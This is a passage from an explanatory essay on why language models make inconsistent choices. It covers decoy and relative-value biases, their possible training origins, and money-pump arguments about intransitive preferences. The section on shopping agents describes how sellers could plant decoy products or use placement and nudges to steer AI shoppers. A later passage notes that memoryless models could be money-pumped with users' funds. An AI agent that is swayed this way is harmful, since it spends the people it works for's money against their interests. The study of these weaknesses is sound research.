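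Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position makes these odds fragile, because models with a strong position bias also tended to break independence. But the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24 across their 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, had the worst possible score for position and one of the best for independence.

### Winners of poor pairs

The options that something was compared with in the past can affect a choice as much as the options beside it now. An animal that judges each food relative to the one it usually appears with may prefer the better food from a poor pair to a more valuable food that was the worse of a rich pair. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave language models the same problem, using imaginary slot machines.

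Eight machines came in four fixed pairs. Their average payouts were $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36, with a typical variation of about $1. A model chose five times from each pair and, after every choice, was shown what both machines had paid. Because the models had no memory between prompts, each prompt included the full record of payouts. After these 20 rounds, the researchers offered all 28 possible pairs once each, without showing any more payouts. They ran the whole experiment 30 times per model.

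In the last round with the original pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine 99% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 70B did so 82% of the time. Two weaker models learned too little for the researchers to analyse their later choices.

The revealing choices were between the better machine from a lower-paying pair and the worse machine from a higher-paying pair. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine over the $18 machine in only 17% of runs, although its prompt listed every payout. It did just as badly in the two similar choices, $24 against $27 and $30 against $33. When the gap was $15, it usually chose correctly. Llama chose each machine about half the time when the gap was $3.

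Hayes and colleagues then varied the prompt. The table shows how often each model took the machine that paid more. The $3 columns average the three choices of that kind, and the $15 columns show the choice between $18 and $33.

| Version of the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $3 gap | GPT-4 Turbo, $15 gap | Llama 2 70B, $3 gap | Llama 2 70B, $15 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 90% | 50% | 87% |
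| Model rates its feelings about each machine | 26% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Model estimates each machine's payout | 92% | 100% | 84% | 97% |
| Record gives the difference between the paired payouts | 3% | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| Record puts each payout on its own line, without round numbers | 82% | 100% | 49% | 87% |

The bias is in the same direction as in people, rodents, birds and insects, but its size depends on the prompt. In an earlier version of the experiment, people sometimes preferred a machine that paid $15 less. GPT-4 Turbo rarely did so with the original prompt, but the comparison is rough because the models saw fewer rounds and steadier payouts.

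The cause of the bias looks different from the one biologists propose for animals. An animal that stores only relative values has lost the information it needs when options appear in new pairs. Hayes and colleagues cite a study in which bumblebees comparing memories from separate settings retrieved only the options' rank order. GPT-4 Turbo still had every payout in its prompt, and it chose well when told to estimate the payouts first. It had trouble using this record, and changing the layout removed most of the bias. People given a similar instruction also improved, but less completely.

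### A small weight on relative value

In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) extended the work to five tasks and four models. They described the models' choices with simple learning rules in which the value of a payout is

(1 − w) × (position in the full range) + w × (position within the pair)

Both positions run from 0 for the lowest payout to 1 for the highest, and w is the weight on relative value. The fitted weight averaged 0.13 with a plain record and 0.26 when the record compared the payouts in each round.

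Even a small weight can reverse a close choice. In the first experiment, where the full range is $15 to $36, the formula applied to average payouts ranks the $18 winner above the $21 loser whenever w is more than 1/8. It ranks the $18 winner above the $33 loser only if w is more than 5/12. A weight between these two values would explain why GPT-4 Turbo failed when the gap was $3 but not when it was $15.

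Adding comparisons to the record raised accuracy on the original pairs and triplets from 75% to 82%, but lowered it on recombined pairs from 77% to 73%. People show the same trade-off. It explains why relative coding can help an animal that keeps meeting the same options together. But GPT-4 was already near its ceiling on most of the original choices. The comparisons didn't improve its accuracy on those choices, and they lowered it on the recombined pairs.

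Hayes and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 7B before any training to chat or follow instructions. They report a robust bias toward relative value that appeared only when the record included comparisons. A perfect chooser would pick the machine with the higher relative value 62.5% of the time. The model did so 61% of the time without comparisons and 91% with them. Adding comparisons also raised the share of units in the network's last layer whose activity tracked relative value from 3% to 72%, and lowered the share tracking absolute value from 19% to 2%. This is direct evidence that the wording of the record changed what the network represented, though it comes from one small model.

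Nobody appears to have repeated the recombination test on models from 2025 or 2026. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that five later models learned to pick profitable card decks faster than people did, but GPT-4 Turbo could already learn which deck pays. A model that reasons before answering might work out the average payouts unprompted and so avoid the bias.

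### Shopping agents and planted options

But reasoning doesn't remove every effect of context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. They changed the shopper's circumstances instead of adding a third product. For example, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the shopper wanted a treat as when the purchase was routine. Reasoning did not reduce these effects in four Qwen 3 models and increased them in two.

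Much of this is sensible, since a shopper who mentions a treat reveals something about what they want. Earlier examples about other products are less obviously relevant, but they also affected the choice. Seven smaller models chose the premium version 74% of the time when all eight examples were indulgent purchases and 49% of the time when all eight were practical.

Like decoys shown to people, the cues had the most effect when a model was otherwise undecided. But Sun and colleagues found that a shift in a model's choices can have a different cause from a similar shift in people's. They tested a theory that such cues make people pay less attention to price and more to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue type showed both changes.

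A seller can add a decoy product to mislead an AI shopper. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a job applicant could similarly submit a second, weaker CV under a false identity. An applicant's old CV could have the same effect by accident if it stayed in the recruiter's files. In both cases, being better than the decoy is not evidence that a CV is good.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) lists decoys as one of four ways platforms and sellers could exploit AI shoppers. Its evidence for decoys comes from an older study of instruction-tuned models and from experiments on people. Its evidence on position is more recent and comes from a test in which shopping agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time. Better placement may therefore be a more dependable way to steer an AI shopper than a decoy.

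Other cues also affect models' choices. The MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 experiments on 17 shopping agents and found that order, ratings, prices and nudges strongly determined their choices, while people were far less sensitive to them. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), reasoning weakened the effect of preselected options on six models but strengthened the effect of social cues. In *Nudging Decision Models* (2026), Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues tested three fast models that choose without generating text, and all three responded more to an automatic nudge than to one that works through reflection.

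When options have clear attributes, a company could remove any option that is worse than another on every attribute before giving the model the list. That would stop the standard decoy, but not every planted option. GPT-4 also favoured a candidate with 3 years of experience in one skill and 6 in another when the third candidate had 1 and 8, which made the favoured candidate look like the balanced choice. The filter would leave the third candidate in because they had the most experience in the second skill.

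## Do the inconsistencies come from training?

Nobody appears to have traced a cycle or a decoy effect in a large language model to particular training data. Researchers have approached the question indirectly. Some have trained small networks from scratch, which lets them control everything the networks learn from. Others have compared language models before and after a stage of training, or swapped training data between models.

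Most language models are trained in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of its prediction errors. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on narrower material, such as instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning), people's ratings of answers, or tasks with rewards.

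### Copying, adaptation and slack

A model that predicts text well must predict what people who disagree will write. Suppose writers are split equally among the three rankings behind the adviser's cycle of meeting places. The model's best predictions would then form the same cycle, with the variation coming from different writers instead of different days. Copying this disagreement produces a mixture of rankings, so it can't violate regularity or make a cycle's three rates add up to more than 2. A model could learn a decoy effect by copying only if its training text included writing by or about people who respond to decoys.

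A context-sensitive rule is an adaptation if it lowered the loss or raised the reward in training. Copying inconsistent writers also lowers the loss, so a more useful test is whether the rule would have improved the loss or reward even if no inconsistent person had contributed to the training data. This could happen if, for example, comparing options helped the model find right answers.

Slack means that nothing in training penalised disagreement between answers to different prompts. In the simplest case, the total loss is

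−Σ ln P(correct answer to prompt i)

where the sum runs over the prompts. No term compares the model's answer to "a or b?" with its answers to "b or c?" and "c or a?". That doesn't make chaos inevitable. The same parameters produce all three answers, and a network that forms one estimate of each option's worth will be consistent without any reward for it. But where training gave little guidance, as it probably did for happy people versus living alligators, the answers can drift apart.

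| If researchers | Copying predicts | Adaptation predicts | Slack predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with people | The same errors as in the text | The same errors only if people faced similar problems | No particular resemblance |
| Train without any human choices | The inconsistency disappears | It remains if the rule still pays | Some inconsistency remains, in no fixed direction |
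| Repeat the training with different random settings | Much the same result | Much the same result | Different results |
| Change the training data | The model follows the new text | The model follows the new rewards | Penalising contradictions removes them |

The explanations can also combine. People may respond to decoys because doing so once helped them, and a model may then copy the habit even though that reason doesn't apply to it.

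### Where training resembles natural selection

Natural selection and training both tend to keep changes that improve a score averaged over many situations, and both can leave in place features that never affected the score. These similarities are a reason to borrow the biologists' explanations.

Evolution and training reward very different things, though. Pretraining rewards only prediction, whereas a nematode gains nothing by predicting what other nematodes would choose. Selection also acts on an animal's whole life, so the harm from repeated contradictory choices adds up. Training usually scores a model's answers to separate prompts separately, which puts less pressure on those answers to be consistent with each other. Long tasks with a single reward at the end are an exception, because the choices within one task share a score.

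Selection can also favour variable choices that look like mistakes. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider many copies of an agent that all face the same two actions. In 80% of generations the environment rewards the first action, and in 20% it rewards the second. Copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. If a share q of the copies takes the first action, the group's long-run growth depends on

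0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 0.8. An agent that mixes its actions this way succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for one that always takes the first action. But a group that always takes the first action dies out the first time the environment rewards the second.

Text prediction leads to the same mixture for a different reason. If 80% of writers give answer A and the model assigns it a probability of q, the average loss is the expression above with its sign reversed. The loss is 0.50 when q is 80% and 0.64 when q is 95%, so the model does best by matching the writers. By contrast, if training rewards answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, the expected reward is highest when the model always answers A. Variability copied from disagreeing writers should therefore shrink under reward training.

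Developers also copy and discard whole models, which is closer to biological selection. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas only on small neural networks, and say these experiments don't show that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

### What networks learn without copying people

Small networks can acquire human-like habits from rewards alone. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, first had Anthropic's Claude 1.3 play imaginary slot machines. It visited four casinos 24 times each, choosing between two machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. The researchers described its choices with a simple learning rule:

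new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payout − old estimate)

The rule fitted best with a learning rate of 0.87 after payouts better than expected and 0.10 after payouts worse than expected. If the estimate for a machine is 25 cents, a win raises it to about 47 cents, but a loss lowers it only to 22.5 cents. People show a weaker form of this asymmetry.

The asymmetry reversed for the other machine when the prompt also reported what that machine would have paid, and it disappeared when the prompt said someone else had played. People had shown the same pattern in matching experiments.

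Schubert and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on similar tasks. These networks learned only from rewards, without text or examples of human choices. They developed all three patterns and earned more than either Claude or people.

So copying isn't necessary for this bias. But the researchers trained the networks on the kind of task they later tested, where the asymmetry appears to be useful. Claude was trained very differently, and they leave open whether it would keep the habit where it costs money. They also acknowledge that some other process could make choices look asymmetric when fitted with this rule. The habit means that the same payouts can have different effects depending on who played, but it doesn't by itself break transitivity or regularity.

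Similar training has produced other features of animal choice. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) rewarded networks for judging noisy signals. The networks learned to trade speed for accuracy and to change their decisions when new information arrived, much as primates do.

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether training networks on realistic problems would produce human habits. They used Claude 2 to invent thousands of everyday prediction tasks, such as estimating weight from calorie intake, and trained networks on the answers that came with the tasks, not on people's guesses. The networks reproduced human patterns across 15 experiments. For example, they learned rising straight-line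 relationships faster than falling ones, as people do. About 75% of the invented relationships between two quantities were straight lines, and most of those sloped upwards.

In the only part of the study that involved choosing between options, networks used several attributes to judge which of two options scored higher on a hidden measure. Networks trained on tasks that ranked the attributes by importance relied mainly on one attribute. Those trained on tasks that showed only whether higher or lower values of each attribute were better weighted the attributes about equally. Those given neither kind of information weighted the attributes in a more graded way. People use the same strategies in these three situations. Networks trained on tasks from a hand-made formula also adopted these strategies, but those trained on realistic tasks predicted individual people's choices better.

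This is good evidence that an environment can shape how a chooser weighs attributes. It is weaker evidence about inconsistency, because the experiments included no decoys or tests for cycles. The tasks also came from a language model, which could have introduced some human assumptions, although Jagadish and colleagues compared the tasks' statistics with real data where they could.

The closest controlled evidence still comes from an agent that Chen, Chang and Howes trained on random gambles, which then responded to decoys as people do. This shows that reward can produce a decoy effect without any human text, but not that language models acquired theirs this way.

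### A useful ability with a costly side effect

Changing the environment after training can reveal a by-product of that training. In *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012) simulated 1,000 generations of artificial animals, each with a tiny neural network. The animals had to predict a repeating string of zeros and ones, two-thirds of which were ones. If the string was short, larger networks evolved to learn it and predicted almost perfectly. If it was too long to learn, the animals predicted a one nearly every time and were right about 67% of the time.

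The researchers then shuffled the sequence to remove any pattern. Animals that had evolved to predict a one every time kept doing so, and were still right 67% of the time. Those that had learned patterns now predicted a one about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell to about 56%, a side effect of the ability to learn patterns that had helped them before.

That ability would still help in many environments where patterns exist only some of the time. In this example, finding a pattern raises accuracy by a third, while looking for one that isn't there lowers it by a ninth, so looking for patterns improves accuracy on average if they exist more than a quarter of the time.

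In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) changed the training environment more directly. People and small transformers saw a ring of pictures and numbers and had to give the number that went with a particular picture. They could memorise each picture's number or notice that it was always three steps clockwise from the picture, and both strategies gave the right answer throughout training.

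Learners found the three-step rule when they saw many different pictures equally often, and memorised the answers when they mostly saw a few pictures. The table shows how often people in the two most extreme groups answered correctly when only one strategy would work.

| Training | New pictures, where only the rule works | Familiar pictures in new surroundings, where only memory works |
|---|---|---|
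| All pictures equally common | 86% | 7% |
| A few pictures very common | 17% | 97% |

The transformers split in much the same way. The mix of training examples determined which strategy they used, even though training had rewarded both. An inconsistency can therefore have a predictable cause in the training data even if no reward directly favoured it.

The resemblance between people and transformers was incomplete. People benefited from seeing more varied examples early in training, but the transformers didn't.

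### Does fine-tuning create the inconsistencies?

The evidence from language models is less clear. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning. In its decoy test, a model chose between a cheaper product and a better, more expensive one, with or without a decoy that was worse than one of them, the target. The score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it. The table also shows a score for the certainty effect, the tendency to switch to a smaller prize when it becomes certain.

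| Model | Instruction-tuned? | Decoy effect, cheaper target | Decoy effect, expensive target | Certainty effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | No | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| DaVinci-002 | Yes | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| DaVinci-003 | Yes, plus human feedback | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.67 |
| T5 | No | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Flan-T5 | Yes | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Mistral | No | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
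| Mistral-Instruct | Yes | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces or amplifies these biases, but this is doubtful for decoys. A model that picks at random scores −0.17, because the target's share falls from a half to a third when the decoy is added. GPT-3's scores before tuning were close to that. A model that never chooses the decoy but otherwise keeps its preferences scores 0. Much of the rise after tuning could therefore come from learning to avoid an obviously bad product.

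Flan-T5 moved towards the cheaper product whichever product the decoy was meant to help, so its two scores are large but have opposite signs, and they average 0.01. Mistral-Instruct responded strongly to decoys that favoured the expensive product, but not to those that favoured the cheaper one.

The certainty effect gives better support, because the score rose with tuning in all three families. A typical question offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, and its counterpart offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain. People often take the larger prize in the first case and the sure one in the second. But a score of 0 could also come from a model that answers at random, so tuning might have revealed a tendency that the untuned model couldn't yet express. The researchers also measured the models differently, having tuned ones write out their choice but comparing the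 probabilities of fixed answers for untuned ones.

Fine-tuning may also cause inconsistent choices. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, only tuned versions of Llama violated transitivity. The researchers gave five base models and five tuned ones choices between gambles, some from Tversky's 1969 study. They ran 600 statistical tests and found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11, seven of them from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Ten were violations of the limits on mixtures, and only one was of weak stochastic transitivity.

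The researchers pooled both presentation orders, so a base model that ignored the gambles and always gave the same answer would pass without having any preferences. Passing therefore doesn't show that base models are more rational. The researchers offer fine-tuning only as a hypothesis about what causes the inconsistencies.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a more direct experiment. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own usual instructions and on each other's, three times with different random settings. They then measured 32 biases in each resulting model. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the instructions were not the main source of the biases. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2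 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

However, the groups overlapped heavily. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions scored 0.028. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here includes the network's design as well as the text it was trained on. The researchers reused the 2023 study's certainty test but not its decoy test.

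Random settings also affected the biases. With the same model and instructions, some biases were near zero in one run and much larger in another, which is what slack predicts, at least for part of the effect. Averaging three runs recovered some of the original model's pattern, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so the biases didn't come only from chance differences between runs.

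Together, these experiments make it unlikely that instruction tuning creates most biases from nothing. Hayes and colleagues provide further evidence, since they found a relative-value bias in a version of Gemma 7B that had no chat or instruction training.

### Would copying be enough?

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) makes the broadest argument that models copy human patterns from their training text. A language model's defining goal is to match the probabilities of human text, and this goal gives it no way to separate acceptable regularities from harmful ones. For example, text supports the statements that nurses work in healthcare, that they often wear blue at work, and that they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Pretraining treats all three as patterns to learn, although the first is part of what the word "nurse" means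 and the last would be a bad basis for guessing who at a party is a nurse.

Resnik's argument is about social prejudice, but it also applies to choice. Nothing in pretraining marks "people prefer the better product" as sensible or "people prefer the product beside a decoy" as a mistake. The argument explains why a model could acquire either pattern, but it doesn't predict which inconsistencies will appear or how large they will be.

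In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Each model then accepted or rejected coin-toss bets, such as one that could win $6 or lose $5. GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.79 times as heavily as gains after a summary that reported strong loss aversion in people, 1.04 times after one that reported almost none, and 1.09 times without a summary. Qwen shifted in the same direction, but much less.

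According to the paper, models copy a bias even from texts that describe it as a bias. But the models were instructed to answer using only the information provided, so a model that adopted the reported behaviour may have been following instructions. More importantly for the origin of biases, the summaries were in the prompt and not in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how training on thousands of such texts would affect a model.

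An experiment with invented currencies avoids the problem with the instructions. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that two currencies had equal value but that people preferred 12 units of one over 11 of the other. Anyone would take the larger amount, so this choice doesn't show which currency people like. The models still favoured the currency people had chosen, about as strongly as when they were told people had accepted a smaller amount to get it.

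The models weighed what people do against expected winnings, and copied people less when copying reduced those winnings. In the version where people really did prefer one currency, that preference shifted 37.5% of the models' choices when following it cost nothing, but only 17% when following it halved the expected winnings. The pattern was less clear in the loss-aversion experiments, where a fictional study of 43 people influenced the models as much as one of 10,583.

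### Accurate learning from a skewed sample

A model can also acquire a bias that none of the writers of its training text had. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that models learn the statistics of their text accurately but don't correct for how the text came to exist. Suppose two restaurants each please 80% of their customers, but one has 72 favourable reviews out of 90 and the other has eight out of 10. A model that relies on the number of favourable reviews will prefer the first, although the restaurants are equally good and every reviewer was fair.

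Scholten and colleagues think this explains more than copying alone, which can't explain why particular biases appear or why models have some that people lack. Their framework is mainly theoretical, and they don't apply it to cycles. They describe two of its five proposed kinds of error as exploratory predictions.

It could apply to them, though, if different people write about different pairs. In an invented example, travellers mostly discuss cameras a and b, sports photographers discuss b and c, and portrait photographers discuss c and a. Each group has a consistent ranking, and in each group 90% of writers prefer the first camera in their pair. A model that predicts each discussion accurately will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 90% of the time. These rates add up to 2.7, above the limit of 2 for a fixed mixture of rankings.

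This would explain why mixtures don't fit all the cycles in models' choices, without assuming that any writer was inconsistent. The pair on offer carries information, as it did for the forager that chose in a circle. But the forager's inference helps it eat, while the model's inference about who is talking helps it predict text and may be useless to a person who just wants a camera. Some of the rankings that Chawla and colleagues recovered could also reflect different groups of writers, but nobody has matched the rankings to such groups.

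### Can developers train the inconsistency away?

Fine-tuning can remove much of a model's position bias in a narrow setting. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on choices between investment portfolios, calculating all the targets from one formula for the value of return and risk. They made one version nearly indifferent to risk and another more cautious. On a scale where 1 means no position bias between identical portfolios, the score rose from 0.84 before fine-tuning to 0.99 in both versions.

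After fine-tuning, the score for independence of irrelevant alternatives rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in the nearly risk-neutral version of the model but fell to 0.80 in the cautious one. Fine-tuning also made the model far more decisive, which lowers this score and may explain some of the drop.

The fitted values allow a rough correction. Before fine-tuning, adding an irrelevant portfolio shifted the model's choices about as much as a 4-percentage-point change in one portfolio's expected return. After fine-tuning, the effect equaled a change of about 0.6 points in the cautious version and 0.1 in the other. Measured in expected return, both versions were therefore much more consistent than before, even though one scored worse.

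That result fits slack as the explanation, since the inconsistency shrank once training tied the answers to a single standard. It doesn't rule out copying or adaptation, because strong new training could override a habit of any origin. The result also comes from one small model that answered without reasoning, in a setting where two numbers described every option.

### Which tests have researchers run on large models?

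The four tests for adaptive explanations of animal choice also apply to models, but researchers have run only some of them. The most complete test so far holds the chooser's situation fixed. Chawla and colleagues did this with their prompts, and the excess inconsistency remained.

Researchers have only partly tested whether changing the training environment changes the choices as predicted. Swapping instruction sets alters thousands of features at once, so it can't show which feature matters. Buchanan and Foster made a targeted change, but they trained the model to have the preferences they wanted and did not test a theory of where the original inconsistency came from. A large-model version of the experiment with pictures and numbers would vary a single statistic, such as how often the first-listed answer is correct, and check whether the order effect changes with it.

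Nobody seems to have shown that an inconsistent rule outperforms consistent ones on the data that trained a large model. Feher da Silva and Baldo came close with their evolved networks, because pattern-seekers did better than the alternatives where patterns existed. To test this in a language model, researchers would have to make a consistent version of the model and compare its loss or reward with the original's on the original training tasks. If the consistent version did equally well, slack would be the better explanation.

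The remaining test is to predict an inconsistency's direction and size from measurements of the training environment. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because they can't see the training data. But OLMo-7B's training data are public, so researchers could count how often the texts favour the first of two options, or record who writes about which pairs, before measuring the model's choices. Until someone does this, calling a large model's inconsistency adaptive is a guess about its training data.

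## Is an inconsistent chooser making a mistake?

Tracing an inconsistency to a model's training data would explain it but not settle whether it was a mistake. The best-known argument that circular choices are mistakes is that someone could make money from them.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a story about an academic with three possible jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But they prefer assistant to full, because that difference in pay is large.

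The dean has already offered the full professorship. The academic prefers the assistant professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap. The academic pays another $20 to move up to associate professor, and a third $20 to move back to full professor. The academic now has the original job and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the scheme, which is called a money pump.

An academic who knows the dean's plan can avoid being exploited by reasoning backwards. Accepting the second swap would lead to accepting the third, which would leave the academic in the original job and $60 poorer. The academic would rather have the assistant professorship and be $20 poorer, and so accepts the first swap and refuses the rest.

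Gustafsson describes a different scheme that works even on someone who looks ahead. With the same jobs and a $20 price, the dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the process:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship at no charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship at no charge.

The academic would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would lead to an assistant professorship. The academic would therefore accept the second, so refusing the first would lead to an associate professorship. The academic would rather be a full professor with $20 less, and so pays. Refusing all three offers would have kept the same job without any payment.

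Someone who resolved in advance to refuse every offer, and stuck to it, would lose nothing. Gustafsson rejects this solution because it means ignoring one's preferences among the options still open. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another scheme that works even against people who look ahead, but it is more cautious than Gustafsson about treating exploitability as proof of irrationality. It notes that the scheme needs an exploiter who persists after being refused.

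Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting such a dean. This doesn't require that people with circular preferences are likely to meet one. The money pump is much weaker as a practical warning. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who broke the rules of rational choice. The review found no evidence that anyone had used a money pump against them.

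Noise can also cost a chooser money, so losing money to a pump doesn't prove that the chooser's preferences form a cycle. Take the earlier chooser with one noisy ranking, who picks a over b 75% of the time, b over c 75% of the time, and c over a 10% of the time. Suppose a seller offers each swap repeatedly until the chooser accepts, at a price too small to affect the choice. The seller needs about 13 offers on average to bring this chooser back to the starting point. If the chooser instead had a cycle, and picked a over b, b over c, and c over a two-thirds of the time each, the seller would need an average of 4.5 offers.

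A language model that receives each offer in a new conversation can't look ahead or remember what it has already paid. So even the dean's first scheme could work on it, and the user whose money it was spending would take the loss. A spending limit would cap that loss without making the model's preferences more consistent.

### What one choice reveals about the next

Ajayi and colleagues give another reason to want consistency, which applies even if nobody exploits the agent. They argue that trusting an agent requires confidence that its values are both reasonable and coherent. An agent with coherent but terrible values would be dangerous, and one that had made only acceptable choices so far would still be hard to trust if those choices didn't help us predict the next one. They think coherence is probably necessary for an AI agent to act safely in situations unlike those it met in training.

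If a chooser has a strict ranking of 500 outcomes and always follows it, an evaluator can work out the whole ranking, and with it every remaining choice, from fewer than 4,000 well-chosen comparisons. Without transitivity or some other pattern, the evaluator would have to check all 124,750 pairs.

Trust depends on predictability, though, and consistency is only one source of predictability. A chooser that always picks a over b, b over c, and c over a is completely predictable on those pairs, while one that follows a consistent ranking only 60% of the time is not. Chawla and colleagues also found that mixtures of rankings often predicted hidden choices better than a single ranking did.

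The argument from trust is therefore strongest against inconsistencies that nobody can explain. Someone who knows how a forager estimates its background rate can predict the cycle in its choices, even for foods it has never encountered. But nobody yet knows which improvement to a person's happiness will make a model more likely to save the alligator instead of the person.

### When each offer changes the menu

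The dean's scheme assumes that the academic's preference between two jobs stays the same whatever else is available. The bird's preferences depended on which places were available. Its best choices among the hedge, the meadow and the cornfield formed a cycle because each pair of places gave it different prospects for the next day.

Suppose a trickster controls access to all three places and charges the bird for every swap. If the trickster keeps all three available, the bird's best plan is to start at the hedge and refuse to move. If the trickster instead makes each pair look like the only places available, the bird may pay for every swap. But to bring the bird back to where it started, the trickster must offer a place that had seemed to be gone, so the trickster succeeds by misleading the bird. Gustafsson accepts that losing to someone with more information needn't be irrational.

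*On money pumps* proves more generally that choices that satisfy none of the standard consistency rules can still be safe from money pumps. *Rational choice* proposes a test that targets the harm more directly. Under this test, choices are irrational if they allow a series of decisions to end in an outcome that the chooser would not have picked from all the outcomes the series made possible. Someone who pays $20 for a job that was available free fails this test. But the test doesn't require contraction consistency, so changing one's choice when the list gets shorter isn't automatically a fault.

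These replies justify the choices of a chooser that responds to what is really available, but not those of one that follows a fixed rule for each pair without taking into account that all three options keep returning. An animal with an inherited rule might choose this way, as might a model that is given only the current offer.

### Could a cycle be reasonable in itself?

The bird's choices form a cycle only because its prospects differ between pairs. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) makes the stronger claim that a person can rationally prefer options in a circle even when nothing else changes. In Baumann's example, Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He hardly notices a difference of $2, but $4 matters to him. The table shows how he weighs each pair, with positive numbers favouring the first meal.

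| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Baumann thinks preferences can form a cycle without being irrational when the choice involves at least two criteria and the importance of a difference isn't proportional to its size. A cycle among meals based on taste alone would still be irrational. If Fred's preferences among three meals form a rational cycle, he has no best option when offered all three and should just pick one.

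Baumann responds to the money pump by saying that a rational person would see what was going on and refuse the deal. This answers the dean's first scheme, but it answers the second, in which the academic sees everything in advance and pays anyway, only if Fred can stick to a plan of refusing. Baumann also argues that the money pump begs the question by assuming that a rational person can always avoid circular preferences.

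Baumann accepts another drawback. Suppose Fred can have one of two vouchers, and the meal each one buys depends on which of three equally likely colours a wheel lands on.

| Colour | First voucher | Second voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Saltimbocca | Spaghetti |
| Green | Spaghetti | Pizza |
| Blue | Pizza | Saltimbocca |

Fred prefers the first voucher's meal whatever the colour, so he seems to have a good reason to choose that voucher. Yet both vouchers give him the same three meals with the same chances. Baumann concludes that the principle of choosing the option that is better in every case needs changing. Many people will instead see this conflict as a reason to reconsider Fred's preferences. His judgement that $4 matters is some evidence that he was wrong to ignore $2 twice.

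Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, reviews the debate and doubts that it has one answer. Some philosophers compare preference to length, which is transitive. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. But the economist Paul Anand points out that preference might be more like sport, where the top team can lose to a lower-ranked team whose style suits the match. Neither comparison proves anything, but the second shows that not every kind of contest is transitive by definition.

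### How many options were there?

Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the foraging models really contain more than three options. If so, the choices in them don't break the rules. His comment fits the broader view of rationality he defends in Gintis (2005), that preferences need only be consistent over "the appropriate choice space". Economists have a similar rule for describing options. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow's version, that a description must include "everything that matters to the agent".

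This is a good answer for the forager whose food b grew only where food was plentiful. The forager rejected c when food was plentiful and chose it when food was scarce. If "c in plenty" and "c in scarcity" are different options, its choices no longer form a cycle.

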